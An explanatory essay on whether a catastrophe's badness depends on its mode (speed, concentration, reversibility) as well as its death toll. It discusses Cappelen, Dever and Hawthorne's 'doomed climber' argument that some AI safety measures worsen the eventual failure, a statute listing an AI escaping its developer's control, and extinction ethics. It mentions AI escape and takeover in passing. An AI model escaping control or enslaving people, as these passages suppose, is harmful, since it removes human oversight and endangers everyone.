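# Whether the Severity of a Catastrophe Depends on How It Happens as Well as on Its Size

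## The question and the argument that raises it

People usually rank catastrophes by size, most often measured by the number of deaths. Two catastrophes with the same death toll can still happen in very different ways. The deaths may occur within an hour or over twenty years, with or without a long warning, and may be concentrated in one town or spread across a thousand. The surviving society may or may not be able to rebuild. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have asked whether such differences make one catastrophe worse than another of equal size.

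A related question is whether more powerful technologies cause more harm when they fail. A more powerful system can do more damage, but people can also use its power to protect themselves against failure, so its failures may not be more harmful. Both questions bear on a recent argument that some AI safety measures leave the world worse off.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, start with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks a bystander for chalk. Chalk is a safety device only in the sense that it would help her climb higher before she falls. A fall now would break a few bones, but she may die if she falls from much higher. They think it would be irresponsible to hand her the chalk.

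They see the same pattern in AI. If a system keeps growing more powerful and a serious failure is coming, a safety measure that only postpones the failure ensures that the system is more powerful when it fails. In the simplest version of the argument, every step is certain. The version that Cappelen and colleagues defend replaces most of the certainties with expectations, and it has four premises.

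1. Certain Failure: the climber will fall, and AI will suffer a serious safety failure. This excludes the happy ending in which the chalk carries her to the top. Only the height of the fall is still open.
2. Getting Worse: the higher we expect the climber to be when she first falls, the worse we should expect the world to be. For AI, the more powerful we expect it to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. This premise ties height to harm.
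3. Comparison: the expected height of the first fall is greater with the chalk than without it, and the expected power of AI at its first failure is greater with the safety measure than without it. No other premise concerns the safety measure itself.
4. Common Decency: if we expect things to go worse when we do something than when we don't, we shouldn't do it. This takes the argument from a forecast to a decision.

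Comparison implies that giving her the chalk raises the expected height of the first fall. Getting Worse implies that whatever raises the expected height also raises the expected badness. It then follows from Common Decency that the bystander should keep the chalk and that AI developers should withhold the safety measure.

Stated carefully, Getting Worse is the claim that ranking the available actions by the expected height of the fall gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness. A single high fall that happens to end well is therefore not a counterexample. The premise also concerns the state of the whole world, not only the climber's injuries. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a high fall might inspire the climber's mother to save hundreds of other climbers when a low fall would not. Such benefits also count when working out expected badness.

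For AI, "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although Cappelen and colleagues call the choice of definition delicate and think various others would serve. The argument applies only to technologies that become more dangerous the longer they go without a serious failure, so it does not count against safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and locking a front door does not make burglars more dangerous. Aircraft maintenance checklists are a closer case, since they may have helped to bring about larger aircraft and so deadlier crashes, but most people think the benefits of air travel far outweigh that harm.

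Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The 2025 version in *Philosophical Studies* keeps the same core assumptions and raises difficulties for three kinds of reply, which hold that safety can improve faster than danger grows, that people can make the failure less harmful, or that the first failure is the wrong thing to focus on.

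### Pillows and spikes

Cappelen and colleagues themselves raise the most interesting complication for Getting Worse. If pillows cover some of the ground below the climber and spikes cover the rest, the damage depends on where she lands as well as on how far she falls. A long fall onto pillows may hurt her less than a short one onto spikes. The corresponding thought about AI is that a more powerful system may also help people build more powerful safety devices, in which case its failure need not be worse than a weaker system's.

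Software security is a present-day example. An AI system that quickly discovers vulnerabilities can help attackers exploit them, but it can also help defenders find and patch them first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it remains uncertain which side gains more. The balance depends partly on who gets access to the models, what research receives funding and what standards govern deployment. AI does offer defenders some protection, but nobody has yet measured how much.

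Cappelen and colleagues answer briefly that the expected damage from a high fall may still be greater than that from a low one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fall from four feet does 1 unit of harm on pillows and 9 on spikes, and a fall from forty feet does 2 on pillows and 40 on spikes. If the two landings are equally likely, the expected harm is 5 for the low fall and 21 for the high one. The bystander should therefore want her to fall early, even though a high fall onto pillows is much better than a low fall onto spikes (2 against 9).

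The answer establishes only a possibility. In the same example, if pillows become more common as the climber goes up, and the chance of a soft landing from forty feet passes about 92 per cent, the expected harm of that fall drops below 5 and she would do better to keep climbing. Uncertainty about the landing therefore does not refute Getting Worse, but the premise's truth depends on whether protection improves fast enough, as power grows, to make up for the longer fall. The improvement must be large in this example because the harm of landing on spikes grows so much with height. If that harm grew more slowly, a smaller improvement would be enough.

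### Scale, mode, severity, power and safeguard

Writers on risk use several of these words in conflicting ways, so it is worth fixing them.

Scale is the size of a catastrophe, measured in deaths unless otherwise stated. Mode is how the catastrophe happens: its speed and cause, how much warning people get, how concentrated the harm is and who bears it, and whether the damage is reversible. Severity is how bad the catastrophe is, all things considered. The definition of severity must leave open whether mode affects it when scale stays the same, because that is the question in dispute.

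In this report, "severity" means how bad a disaster would be overall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word more narrowly. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk, up to all future generations), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability.

Researchers have classified the many parts of mode for various purposes. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify extinction risks by how they start, how they grow to a global scale and how they reach everyone. If terrorists release an engineered virus and it becomes a pandemic, the risk is malicious in origin and cascading in growth, meaning that it gets large through many moderate steps. They classify risks this way to find the points at which people could stop each kind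 of disaster, not to judge which kind would be worse.

Laws sometimes define a catastrophe by both its size and how it happens. California's SB 53 (2025), a statute on the largest AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Sixty deaths in one such incident would therefore meet the definition, but sixty deaths spread across sixty incidents would not. Legislators may have had practical reasons for requiring a single incident, so the statute is poor evidence that they thought the single incident morally worse.

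Power is how much a system can change in the world, for good or ill. If power were defined as the capacity to do harm, Getting Worse would look almost trivially true. Bostrom similarly says that as humanity's powers grow, so do their potential consequences, both good and bad.

A safeguard is anything that makes a failure less likely (prevention) or less harmful once it happens (mitigation). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide mitigation into response, which keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They add that the boundaries are not sharp. The 10,000-death threshold for an AI failure blurs them further. If emergency measures limit an accident to 9,000 deaths when it would have killed 20,000, they have mitigated it in the ordinary sense, but under the definition the first failure has not yet occurred.

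In the climbing story, height stands for power, the landing is part of the mode, and severity includes the injury and everything else that follows from the fall. Scale has little role in the story because at most one person dies.

### Three things that "mode matters" can mean

Someone who thinks the way a catastrophe happens affects its severity could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

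One claim is that how a catastrophe happens matters in itself. On this view, if two catastrophes kill the same number of people and have identical aftermaths, one can still be worse, perhaps because all the deaths fell on one community or because the victims had no chance to protect themselves. This is a claim about value, and no record of what happened after past disasters could settle it, because the comparison assumes the aftermaths are the same.

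A less controversial claim is that how a catastrophe happens affects the losses that follow it. Two disasters may kill the same number of people, but if only one leaves hospitals working, their losses over the following years will differ. Disaster records are the right evidence for this claim. The claim requires some line between the catastrophe and what comes after it, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that this line is clearer in some cases than in others. We naturally count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami. The deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic also seem to be part of it, while the educational, economic and cultural damage of later years looks more like an after-effect, though it arguably should still count when we judge how large a catastrophe the pandemic was. Greaves argues that when humanity's whole future is at stake,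 most of the loss lies outside the event on any natural way of drawing its boundaries.

Whether this second claim is about mode or scale depends on how we measure scale. Imagine two epidemics that each kill 100,000 people. After the first, life returns to normal within a year. The second bankrupts hospitals and keeps children out of school for a long time, and suppose these later losses are as bad as another 50,000 deaths. If we measure scale in deaths, the epidemics are the same size, but the second is more severe because of the difference in mode. If we measure scale by the total value lost, the second epidemic is bigger, with losses equivalent to 150,000 deaths rather than 100,000. The two are then no longer equal in size, and the claim that mode changes the later losses becomes a claim about scale.

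Some definitions of catastrophe measure total loss. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), for example, proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about. On a measure that broad, even a difference that mode makes in itself would be counted as part of scale, because anyone who thought deaths without warning were worse could enter the difference as extra value lost. Counting scale in deaths keeps the question from being settled by definition, but it means that some terrible outcomes count as small. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill few people, yet Greaves lists it among the outcomes that could be about as bad as extinction. On a count of deaths, most of its badness has to come from its mode, above all from the fact that nobody can undo it.

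The remaining claim is that mode varies with power, meaning that stronger systems fail in different ways from weaker ones. They might fail faster, with less warning, or with better protections in place to limit the damage. This claim connects the comparison of equal death tolls with the argument about AI. Getting Worse concerns how bad we should expect the world to be, so a change in mode can bear on it by altering the later losses, or directly if mode counts in itself. A change in mode can also alter the death toll, as when a warning gives people time to leave, and neither side disputes that this matters.

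Cappelen and colleagues compare increasing an AI system's power to climbing a cliff. They concede that above a certain height every fall is fatal, so climbing further makes the fall no worse. But they doubt that AI has such a ceiling, because an AI system could kill everyone but could also enslave and torture people for eternity. The death toll does have a ceiling, since a failure cannot kill more people than there are. Eternal torture is worse than extinction, but not because it kills more people. So if a failure would already kill everyone, more power can make it worse only by changing how it happens.

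## Are many deaths at once worse than the same number spread out?

On 11 November 2000, a fire on a funicular train in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people. The country observed two days of mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson contrasts the fire with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in the same year, which few people would call a catastrophe. However, he misdates the fire to 2010, and 552 is that year's road toll. The toll for 2000 was 976, according to the table *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*, or about six road deaths for every death at Kaprun, so the contrast is sharper than he suggests.

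Stefánsson then asks whether, with the death toll held equal, it is worse for 155 people to die in one accident than in a hundred accidents spread over four months. This question concerns concentration, the part of a catastrophe's mode that is easiest to analyze mathematically.

### Three definitions applied to Kaprun

One natural definition of a catastrophe, which Stefánsson takes from Peterson's *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002), uses a threshold. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how desirable someone finds it, and an outcome is a catastrophe if its utility is at or below a chosen value. If Austria sets that value suitably, the Kaprun fire counts as a catastrophe and a single road accident does not.

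Whether 155 road deaths together count as a catastrophe depends on whether they make up one outcome or many. If the government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die as a result, it seems natural to treat the deaths as one outcome of that decision, and that outcome may well fall below the threshold. If no single decision led to the deaths, it is more natural to treat them as 155 small outcomes, none of them catastrophic. The definition gives no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

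The decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined catastrophe for risks rather than outcomes. In the definition that Stefánsson draws from Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), a risk is a probability p of k deaths. Of two risks with the same expected number of deaths (p × k), the one with the larger k is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. According to Stefánsson, this definition is now fairly common in theoretical economics and social choice theory. It holds the expected number of deaths fixed, which isolates the effect of concentrating deaths in a single event.

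Keeney's definition can only rank risks beforehand, so it cannot rank the Kaprun fire against 155 road deaths once they have all happened. Stefánsson supposes that exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and that there is also an independent 1-in-155 chance each day of a train accident that kills exactly 155. Roads and railways then each have an expected toll of one death a day, but the railways are the more catastrophic risk.

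How much more catastrophic the railways look depends on the period over which we add up the deaths. On these numbers, they would have no deaths in about 9 per cent of years and several hundred in others. The standard deviation of the yearly toll, which measures how far it typically differs from its average, would be about 237 deaths against an average of 365. For the toll per century, the standard deviation would be about 2,400 against an average of 36,500, so a government that looked only at that toll would see little difference between the two.

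Stefánsson's remaining definition comes from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who defines a catastrophe as an event that does harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. This fits ordinary usage best. The Kaprun fire broke with the normal course of events in Austria, while the road deaths, even added together, were part of it. But Posner's definition includes suddenness, so it cannot help us find out whether suddenness makes deaths worse. It also depends on how events seem to people. People in a country with a train fire every month might stop regarding the fires as catastrophes, even though each one would still kill as many people.

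### Spreading a risk without changing its average

Suppose one person is certain to die. Now replace that certainty with a coin toss that decides whether nobody dies or two people die. The expected number of deaths is still one. Economists call this change a mean-preserving spread because it moves probability from a middle outcome to lower and higher ones without changing the average.

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use this idea to generalise Keeney's definition. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if its distribution of deaths is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between them.

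We can also express this in terms of badness, where b(d) is the badness of d deaths and b(0) = 0. If every death adds the same amount, only the expected number of deaths matters. If each further death adds more than the one before, making the death toll more variable without changing its expected value raises the expected badness, so a planner who minimises expected badness will be catastrophe averse. If each further death adds less, the planner will be catastrophe accepting.

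A risk with a higher variance (the square of the standard deviation) is not necessarily more catastrophic in this sense. For example, one risk might have a 10 per cent chance of causing 10 deaths and otherwise cause none. Another might have a 5 per cent chance of causing 11 deaths, a 45 per cent chance of causing one and a 50 per cent chance of causing none. Both have one expected death. The first has the higher variance, 9 against 5.5, but the second could cause more deaths, so neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which to prefer.

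Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the definition with the American president and vice-president, who do not travel together. Suppose each flight has a 0.01 chance of a crash that kills everyone aboard, crashes are independent, and we count only the two leaders' deaths.

| Plan | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
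| Apart | 0.9801 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Flying together is a mean-preserving spread of flying apart. In the lower row, the chance that exactly one leader dies is 0.0198. Moving half of that probability to each of the other two outcomes gives the upper row. The chance that nobody dies rises by 0.0099 to 0.99, and the chance that both die rises by 0.0099 to 0.01.

Flying apart makes the loss of both leaders a hundred times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one, from 0.01 to 0.0199. The expected badness is 0.01 × b(2) if they fly together and 0.0198 × b(1) + 0.0001 × b(2) if they fly apart. Flying apart is therefore better exactly when losing both leaders is more than twice as bad as losing one (b(2) > 2 × b(1)). This is plausible for a government, since the vice-president is there to take over if the president dies.

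A family might reasonably prefer the risk of dying together to the certainty of losing one member. Rheinberger and Treich quote a 1968 example in which the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they split up, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die and a three-in-four chance that all survive. Under either plan, each person has a one-in-four chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought they should fly together because it nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

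Schelling's reasoning can be put in the same terms by counting each death as 1 and each surviving relative's grief as g. If the family splits up, the harm is certain to be 1 + 3g. If they fly together, the expected harm is 1, because if any of them die, they all do, and no one in the family is left to grieve. Flying together is the more catastrophic plan, but it is better by 3g. Friends and relatives at home would still grieve, which is presumably why he wrote "nearly".

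In one case, several deaths together are worse than the sum of the same deaths taken singly, and in the other they are less bad. In both, the difference comes from what happens to the people left behind.

### The conflict with fairness

Keeney's main result is that, if the risks are independent, a planner who cares only about the number of deaths cannot consistently have both catastrophe aversion and risk equity, a preference for spreading the chance of dying evenly across people.

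The reason is clearest with two people. Suppose that one has a chance p of dying and the other a chance q. Both die with probability pq, and exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq. The expected badness is therefore

(p + q) × b(1) + pq × [b(2) − 2b(1)].

If the chances become more equal while their sum stays the same, the left-hand term does not change but pq rises. This is because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as they get closer together. For a catastrophe-averse planner, b(2) is more than twice b(1), so the bracket is positive and the more equal arrangement is worse. If a planner prefers the more equal arrangement, the bracket must be negative, so the planner is catastrophe accepting. Intuitively, more people can die at once when a risk is shared out than when it is concentrated on a few.

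Stefánsson's example has two doctors, Ann and Bob, in a remote village that would have great difficulty attracting new ones. He considers four options, each with one expected death.

| Option | Chance that both die | Are their chances of dying equal? | How often do they share the same fate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0 | No | Never |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 0 | Yes | Never |
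| Each faces a separate coin toss | 0.25 | Yes | Half the time |
| One coin toss decides whether both die or neither does | 0.5 | Yes | Always |

Comparing Ann's certain death with the separate coin tosses shows Keeney's conflict. The tosses are fairer to Ann, but they create a one-in-four chance that the village loses both its doctors.

Tossing one coin to choose the victim avoids this conflict. Ann and Bob have equal chances, and the village is sure to keep a doctor. This works because the risks are no longer independent, since Bob lives if Ann dies. Rheinberger and Treich report, from work with Carole Bernard, that Keeney's conflict extends beyond independent risks, provided that moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not reduce the correlation between their fates. The coin toss does not meet that condition. A government can hold such a lottery to choose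 who goes on a dangerous mission, but it cannot easily ensure that a chemical leak that kills one resident will spare the neighbours.

The coin toss does not make the doctors' outcomes equal, since one always dies and the other survives. Their outcomes are equal in every case only if they both die or both survive, and with one expected death this means an even chance of losing both. No lottery can remove this conflict, but it is less troubling than the other one because equality of outcomes is a doubtful goal here. If Ann is going to die, it does her no good for Bob to die too. The goal makes more sense for Schelling's family, where any survivors would grieve for the dead.

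Keeney's conflict is also less general than it may sound. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer 1993) compares several risks that each carry one expected death in a group of 1,000 people. In the first, every member has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. In the second, two members each have a one-in-two chance and the rest are safe. In the third, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together. Many people would prefer the first risk to the second because it seems fairer, and to the third because they fear disaster. According to Linnerooth-Buyer, Keeney's argument implies that no one who maximises expected utility can hold both preferences.

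The argument rules out holding both attitudes only if they apply at every number of deaths. Suppose that badness rises slightly less than in proportion to the number of deaths d (say as d to the power 0.9) up to twenty deaths, but then climbs steeply, to 10,000 for 1,000 deaths. The expected badness is about 0.95 for the shared independent risk, 0.97 for the risk concentrated on two people and 10 for the common disaster. A planner can thus favour fairness when few lives are at stake and avoid concentration when many are. That would not work for the village, where badness climbs steeply from the second death.

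### Formulas for a fair and cautious planner

Economists have looked for a formula that gives proper weight to each of these concerns. We can compare some of the candidates using the example of the doctors if we count a living doctor as 1 and a dead one as 0. Higher totals are better.

A utilitarian planner adds up expected utilities and gets 1 for all four options. An ex ante prioritarian planner gives extra weight to people with poor prospects by applying a function such as the square root to each person's chance of survival, then adds the results. Ann's certain death scores 1 and the other three options score about 1.41. This planner cares about fair chances but is indifferent to whether the village loses both doctors at once. Rheinberger and Treich show that the same indifference follows from every rule based only on individuals' prospects, because those prospects contain no information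 about who dies together.

A planner has to consider the whole group in each possible outcome to be sensitive to concentration. Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule in 2010 that does this, under which an outcome's value is the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. With the square root again, an outcome with one doctor alive is worth 0.25 and an outcome with both alive is worth 1. Ann's certain death and the coin toss between the doctors each score 0.25, the separate tosses score 0.375 and the shared fate scores 0.5. The rule penalises inequality between the living and the dead, so it favours the shared fate, which is the most catastrophic option.

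Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rule in 2008 with a parameter that can make it catastrophe averse. Setting the parameter at 0.5 reverses the order. The shared fate then scores 0.75, the separate tosses score 0.875, and both Ann's certain death and the coin toss between the doctors score 1.

The coin toss between the doctors seems the best of the four options, but none of these rules ranks it above all the others. Fleurbaey's rule and Bommier and Zuber's both rank it equal to letting Ann die, because exactly one doctor dies either way. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson argues that standard views of this kind miss a weak principle. It holds that raising the survival chance of the person more likely to die is better than raising the other person's, if the two do not differ in any other morally relevant respect. Adding this principle would break the tie in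 favour of the coin toss.

There may be more ways to respect both fair prospects and good outcomes than general theory suggests. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) finds more of them in cases where each person either lives or dies than in cases where well-being can take many values.

Rules that are sensitive to concentration can also recommend a plan that is worse for every person at risk. Suppose that losing one doctor has a badness of 1 and losing both has a badness of 3. The shared fate, a 50 per cent chance that both die and otherwise both live, has an expected badness of 1.5. A second plan carries a 5 per cent chance that both die, and otherwise a coin toss decides which one dies. This plan raises each doctor's chance of dying from 50 to 52.5 per cent but lowers the expected badness to 1.1. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose it, even though both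 doctors would choose the shared fate if they cared only about their own survival.

This objection is easy to answer in the village case, because the plan is not worse for everyone once we count the villagers' interests. They are better off with one doctor than with an even chance of none. But if only the potential victims had a stake, a planner who still chose the second plan would be raising everyone's risk of death just to make the deaths less concentrated.

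### Peterson's inconsistency result

Peterson questions whether catastrophe aversion can be rational at all. He sets out several conditions that a catastrophe-averse decision rule should meet and proves that no rule can meet them all. Stefánsson adds that if catastrophes are defined by a threshold, aversion to them violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Rejecting expected utility theory as too demanding is therefore not a sufficient reply.

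A strict threshold for catastrophe can lead to bad choices. Suppose a planner defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 people, and always minimises the probability of catastrophe before considering anything else. If the options are 99 certain deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 deaths, the planner must choose the 99 deaths. To avoid this result, the planner must allow other considerations to outweigh a small enough chance of catastrophe, and then the threshold no longer has absolute priority.

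Peterson concludes that we should replace "rigid" catastrophe aversion with a "non-rigid" form. In his view, the rigid form includes the maximin rule, under which we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and some versions of the precautionary principle. He later made a related argument against the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem disputes that argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

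The result is a much weaker objection to catastrophe aversion in Keeney's sense. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a person averse to mean-preserving spreads considers the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst, and how likely each is. Such a person can still maximise expected utility, provided that each further death counts for more than the last. There is no threshold, and a small enough chance of a large toll can always be outweighed.

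Could some outcomes be so bad that no small gain justifies any risk of them? Stefánsson considers a project that would raise the world's income by 0.1 per cent but add some risk of human extinction. Expected utility theory implies that the project is worth doing if the added risk is small enough, which some people find hard to accept. He replies that we risk our own lives for small gains all the time, for instance when we cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The reply has some force, but a person who crosses the road risks only their own life.

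### Is concentration bad in itself?

Catastrophe aversion can therefore be coherent, though it sacrifices some fairness. Whether it is justified when the deaths have no further effects is a separate question, and the standard examples help less to answer it than they seem to.

Stefánsson says Keeney's definition is plausible only if we read "fatality" very broadly, perhaps as any loss of welfare, because some losses destabilise a society much more than others. But suppose we apply this reading to the doctors, counting each death as a loss of 1 and the village being left without a doctor as a further loss of 3. The coin toss between the doctors then has an expected loss of 1, while the shared fate has an even chance of a loss of 5, for an expected loss of 2.5. Keeney's definition does not apply, because the expected losses are no longer equal. A planner can prefer the coin toss without any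 special aversion to catastrophes, because it has the lower expected loss.

The same is true of the president and vice-president. If a third person could take over at once and govern just as well, there would be little reason to keep them on separate planes. Schelling's family example supports the opposite choice for the same sort of reason. This reasoning applies even to the most extreme example in this literature. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected toll is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would give priority to the second risk, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people. This is very plausible, since farms, hospitals and governments would collapse, and many of the survivors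 would suffer or die as a result.

A fair test has to remove these effects. Suppose 100 hermits live on 100 islands, with no families, no shared projects and no one who will ever learn what happened to them. In one case, one of them is certain to die. In the other, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that all of them will. It is hard to find anything that makes the second risk worse. Some people may still feel that the loss of all 100 would be especially terrible, though intuitions about such strange cases are weak evidence. They would have to explain why one hermit's death is worse because hermits on other islands died too.

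They would also have to accept more deaths in some cases. Rheinberger and Treich describe a common way to model these attitudes, in which the badness of d deaths is d raised to some power, and a power above 1 represents catastrophe aversion. If we apply this to each accident separately with a power of 1.2, the Kaprun fire is as bad as about 425 accidents that each kill one person. A planner who could prevent either the fire or 400 separate deaths would have to prevent the fire. With a power of 1.37, the fire would be worse than all 976 road deaths of that year, if each had happened in a separate accident. Linnerooth-Buyer reports the objection that this approach values people's lives more if they die in large numbers.

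The answer also depends on which deaths we count together. If we apply the same formula to a country's total deaths in a year instead of to each accident, a train fire that kills 155 people is exactly as bad as 155 separate deaths in the same year, because both raise the total by the same amount. To count the fire as worse, we have to treat the deaths at Kaprun as a group of their own. Rheinberger and Treich's definition does not specify whether a common cause, time or place makes deaths belong together, and Peterson's definition left the same gap. If concentration mattered in itself, we would need a reason for choosing one of these criteria.

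Regulators in several European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen, and in some of these limits the permitted frequency falls faster than the death toll rises. Under a limit with a slope of 2 on logarithmic axes, accidents that kill 100 or more must be a hundred times rarer than accidents that kill ten or more. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits lack a good theoretical basis. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money, so the result is the same whether the deaths happen at once or are spread out.

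The economist Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, thinks that societies tend to give concentrated losses too much weight. When 130 people died in an air crash near Pittsburgh in 1994, Americans saw a catastrophe, but not in the roughly 1,000 deaths on the roads that week. He argues that the same habit of mind helped to end the building of nuclear plants in the United States, although coal was far more dangerous to health. Deaths from air pollution are scattered, and people can rarely trace them to a particular power station. He does accept that the fear and distress of people who hear about a disaster are real losses. But these too are effects on survivors. (What people prefer when researchers ask them directly is a separate question, and many of them turn out not to be catastrophe averse.)

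Linnerooth-Buyer offers the best reason for thinking that something besides the aftermath matters. She distinguishes an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to collective fates, in which one chance event decides what happens to everyone. A person may prefer to "flip the coin" for themselves even if the odds are the same. If so, the way a catastrophe happens would matter, without valuing anyone's life more because others died too. Expected utility theory excludes this preference because it assigns utility only to outcomes, not to how chance produces them. Linnerooth-Buyer replies that the theory is the wrong test, because many people keep violating it even after someone points out the violation.

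Her distinction is useful, but independence is different from control. She borrows an example of two chemicals, each given to 1,000 people. One gives every person a 1-in-1,000 risk of cancer. The other has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone a 1-in-100 risk. Each person's overall risk is the same, but the second chemical makes people's outcomes less independent, because they all depend on whether it is harmful. People who take the first chemical still have no more control over whether they get cancer than people who take the second. A driver has some control, because they can slow down or stay at home. Helplessness may be a good reason to think that passengers trapped in a burning train suffered a worse kind of death than drivers who took a known risk, but it would be just as good a reason if only one passenger had died.

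The loss of a language fits neither side neatly. If a flood kills all the speakers of a language, the language dies with them, whereas it would have survived if the same number of deaths had been spread among larger peoples. Someone who thinks that languages and cultures have value of their own can count this as a loss even if no survivor misses the language. This gives them a reason to care about which people die together, but no reason to think it worse for 155 strangers to die together than separately.

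## Does the badness of human extinction depend on how it happens?

When many people die together, most of the extra harm seems to fall on the survivors, but human extinction leaves no survivors. The population ends at zero however extinction happens, so if one extinction is worse than another, the difference must come from how humanity ended or from what would otherwise have followed.

Extinctions can differ in how many people die early. A war that killed everyone would cut short about 8 billion lives. If people stopped having children, humanity would also end, but nobody would have to die early. The cleanest comparison at equal scale is therefore between two catastrophes that kill everyone in different ways.

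### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates the process by which humanity ends (Going Extinct) from the state of there being no humans afterwards (Being Extinct). Two people can agree that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would be bad but disagree about why. One may think it bad only because billions of people would suffer and die early. The other may agree that those harms are bad but think the worst part is that a vast number of future people would never exist.

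Someone who counts only the suffering and early deaths holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. Someone who also counts the missing future holds a further-loss view. Pro-extinctionists disagree with both because they think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist. Some believe life contains too much suffering to be worth starting, and others believe humans do too much damage to animals and the natural world.

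We can draw each view as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and badness up the side. If every death adds the same amount of badness, the three lines climb together until the last person dies. At that point the equivalence theorist's line levels off, the further-loss theorist's line jumps, and the pro-extinctionist's line drops, though not necessarily to zero, since the deaths have still happened.

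The size of the jump depends on how much value the future would have held. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years, which is 62,500 times the present population. If the loss of each future life counted for even a thousandth as much as an early death, the jump would be more than 60 times as large as the whole rise in badness before it.

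### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for the further-loss view comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Surveys have found that most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because only the death of everyone rules out all future people and everything they might achieve.

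If only the number of deaths matters, most people are right. With 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99 per cent causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 0.08 billion. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a reason to doubt that deaths are all that matters. If humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time, and the main difference seems to be that others will survive them.

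Parfit's conclusion also depends on what happens to the survivors of the smaller war. Suppose that losing humanity's whole future is as bad as L billion early deaths, and that the survivors have a chance r of rebuilding and regaining that future. If they fail, the future is lost anyway. The two differences in expected badness are then:

- between peace and 99 per cent dead: 7.92 + (1 − r) × L
- between 99 and 100 per cent dead: 0.08 + r × L

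If r is the survivors' chance of recovery and L is the value of the future that extinction would prevent, the difference between killing 99 and 100 per cent of people is greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent only if (2r − 1) × L is more than 7.84. If the survivors are sure to recover, L needs only to exceed 7.84, slightly less than the loss of everyone now alive. If they have less than an even chance, the difference between peace and 99 per cent is greater however valuable the future would have been. So even someone who accepts the further-loss view needs to know whether the war has left the survivors able to farm, have children and rebuild, because if their recovery is in doubt, part of the jump on the graph comes before the last death.

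In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes an extreme case in which perhaps one man and one woman survive. They can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by their total happiness, would still consider a few happy lives better than none, but Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was.

The future may also matter for reasons other than the number of happy people in it. Finneron-Burns quotes Parfit's description of people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They too would think extinction extremely bad, because the highest achievements would probably have come in later centuries. For them, a virus that permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason would be about as bad as extinction, even if it killed no one.

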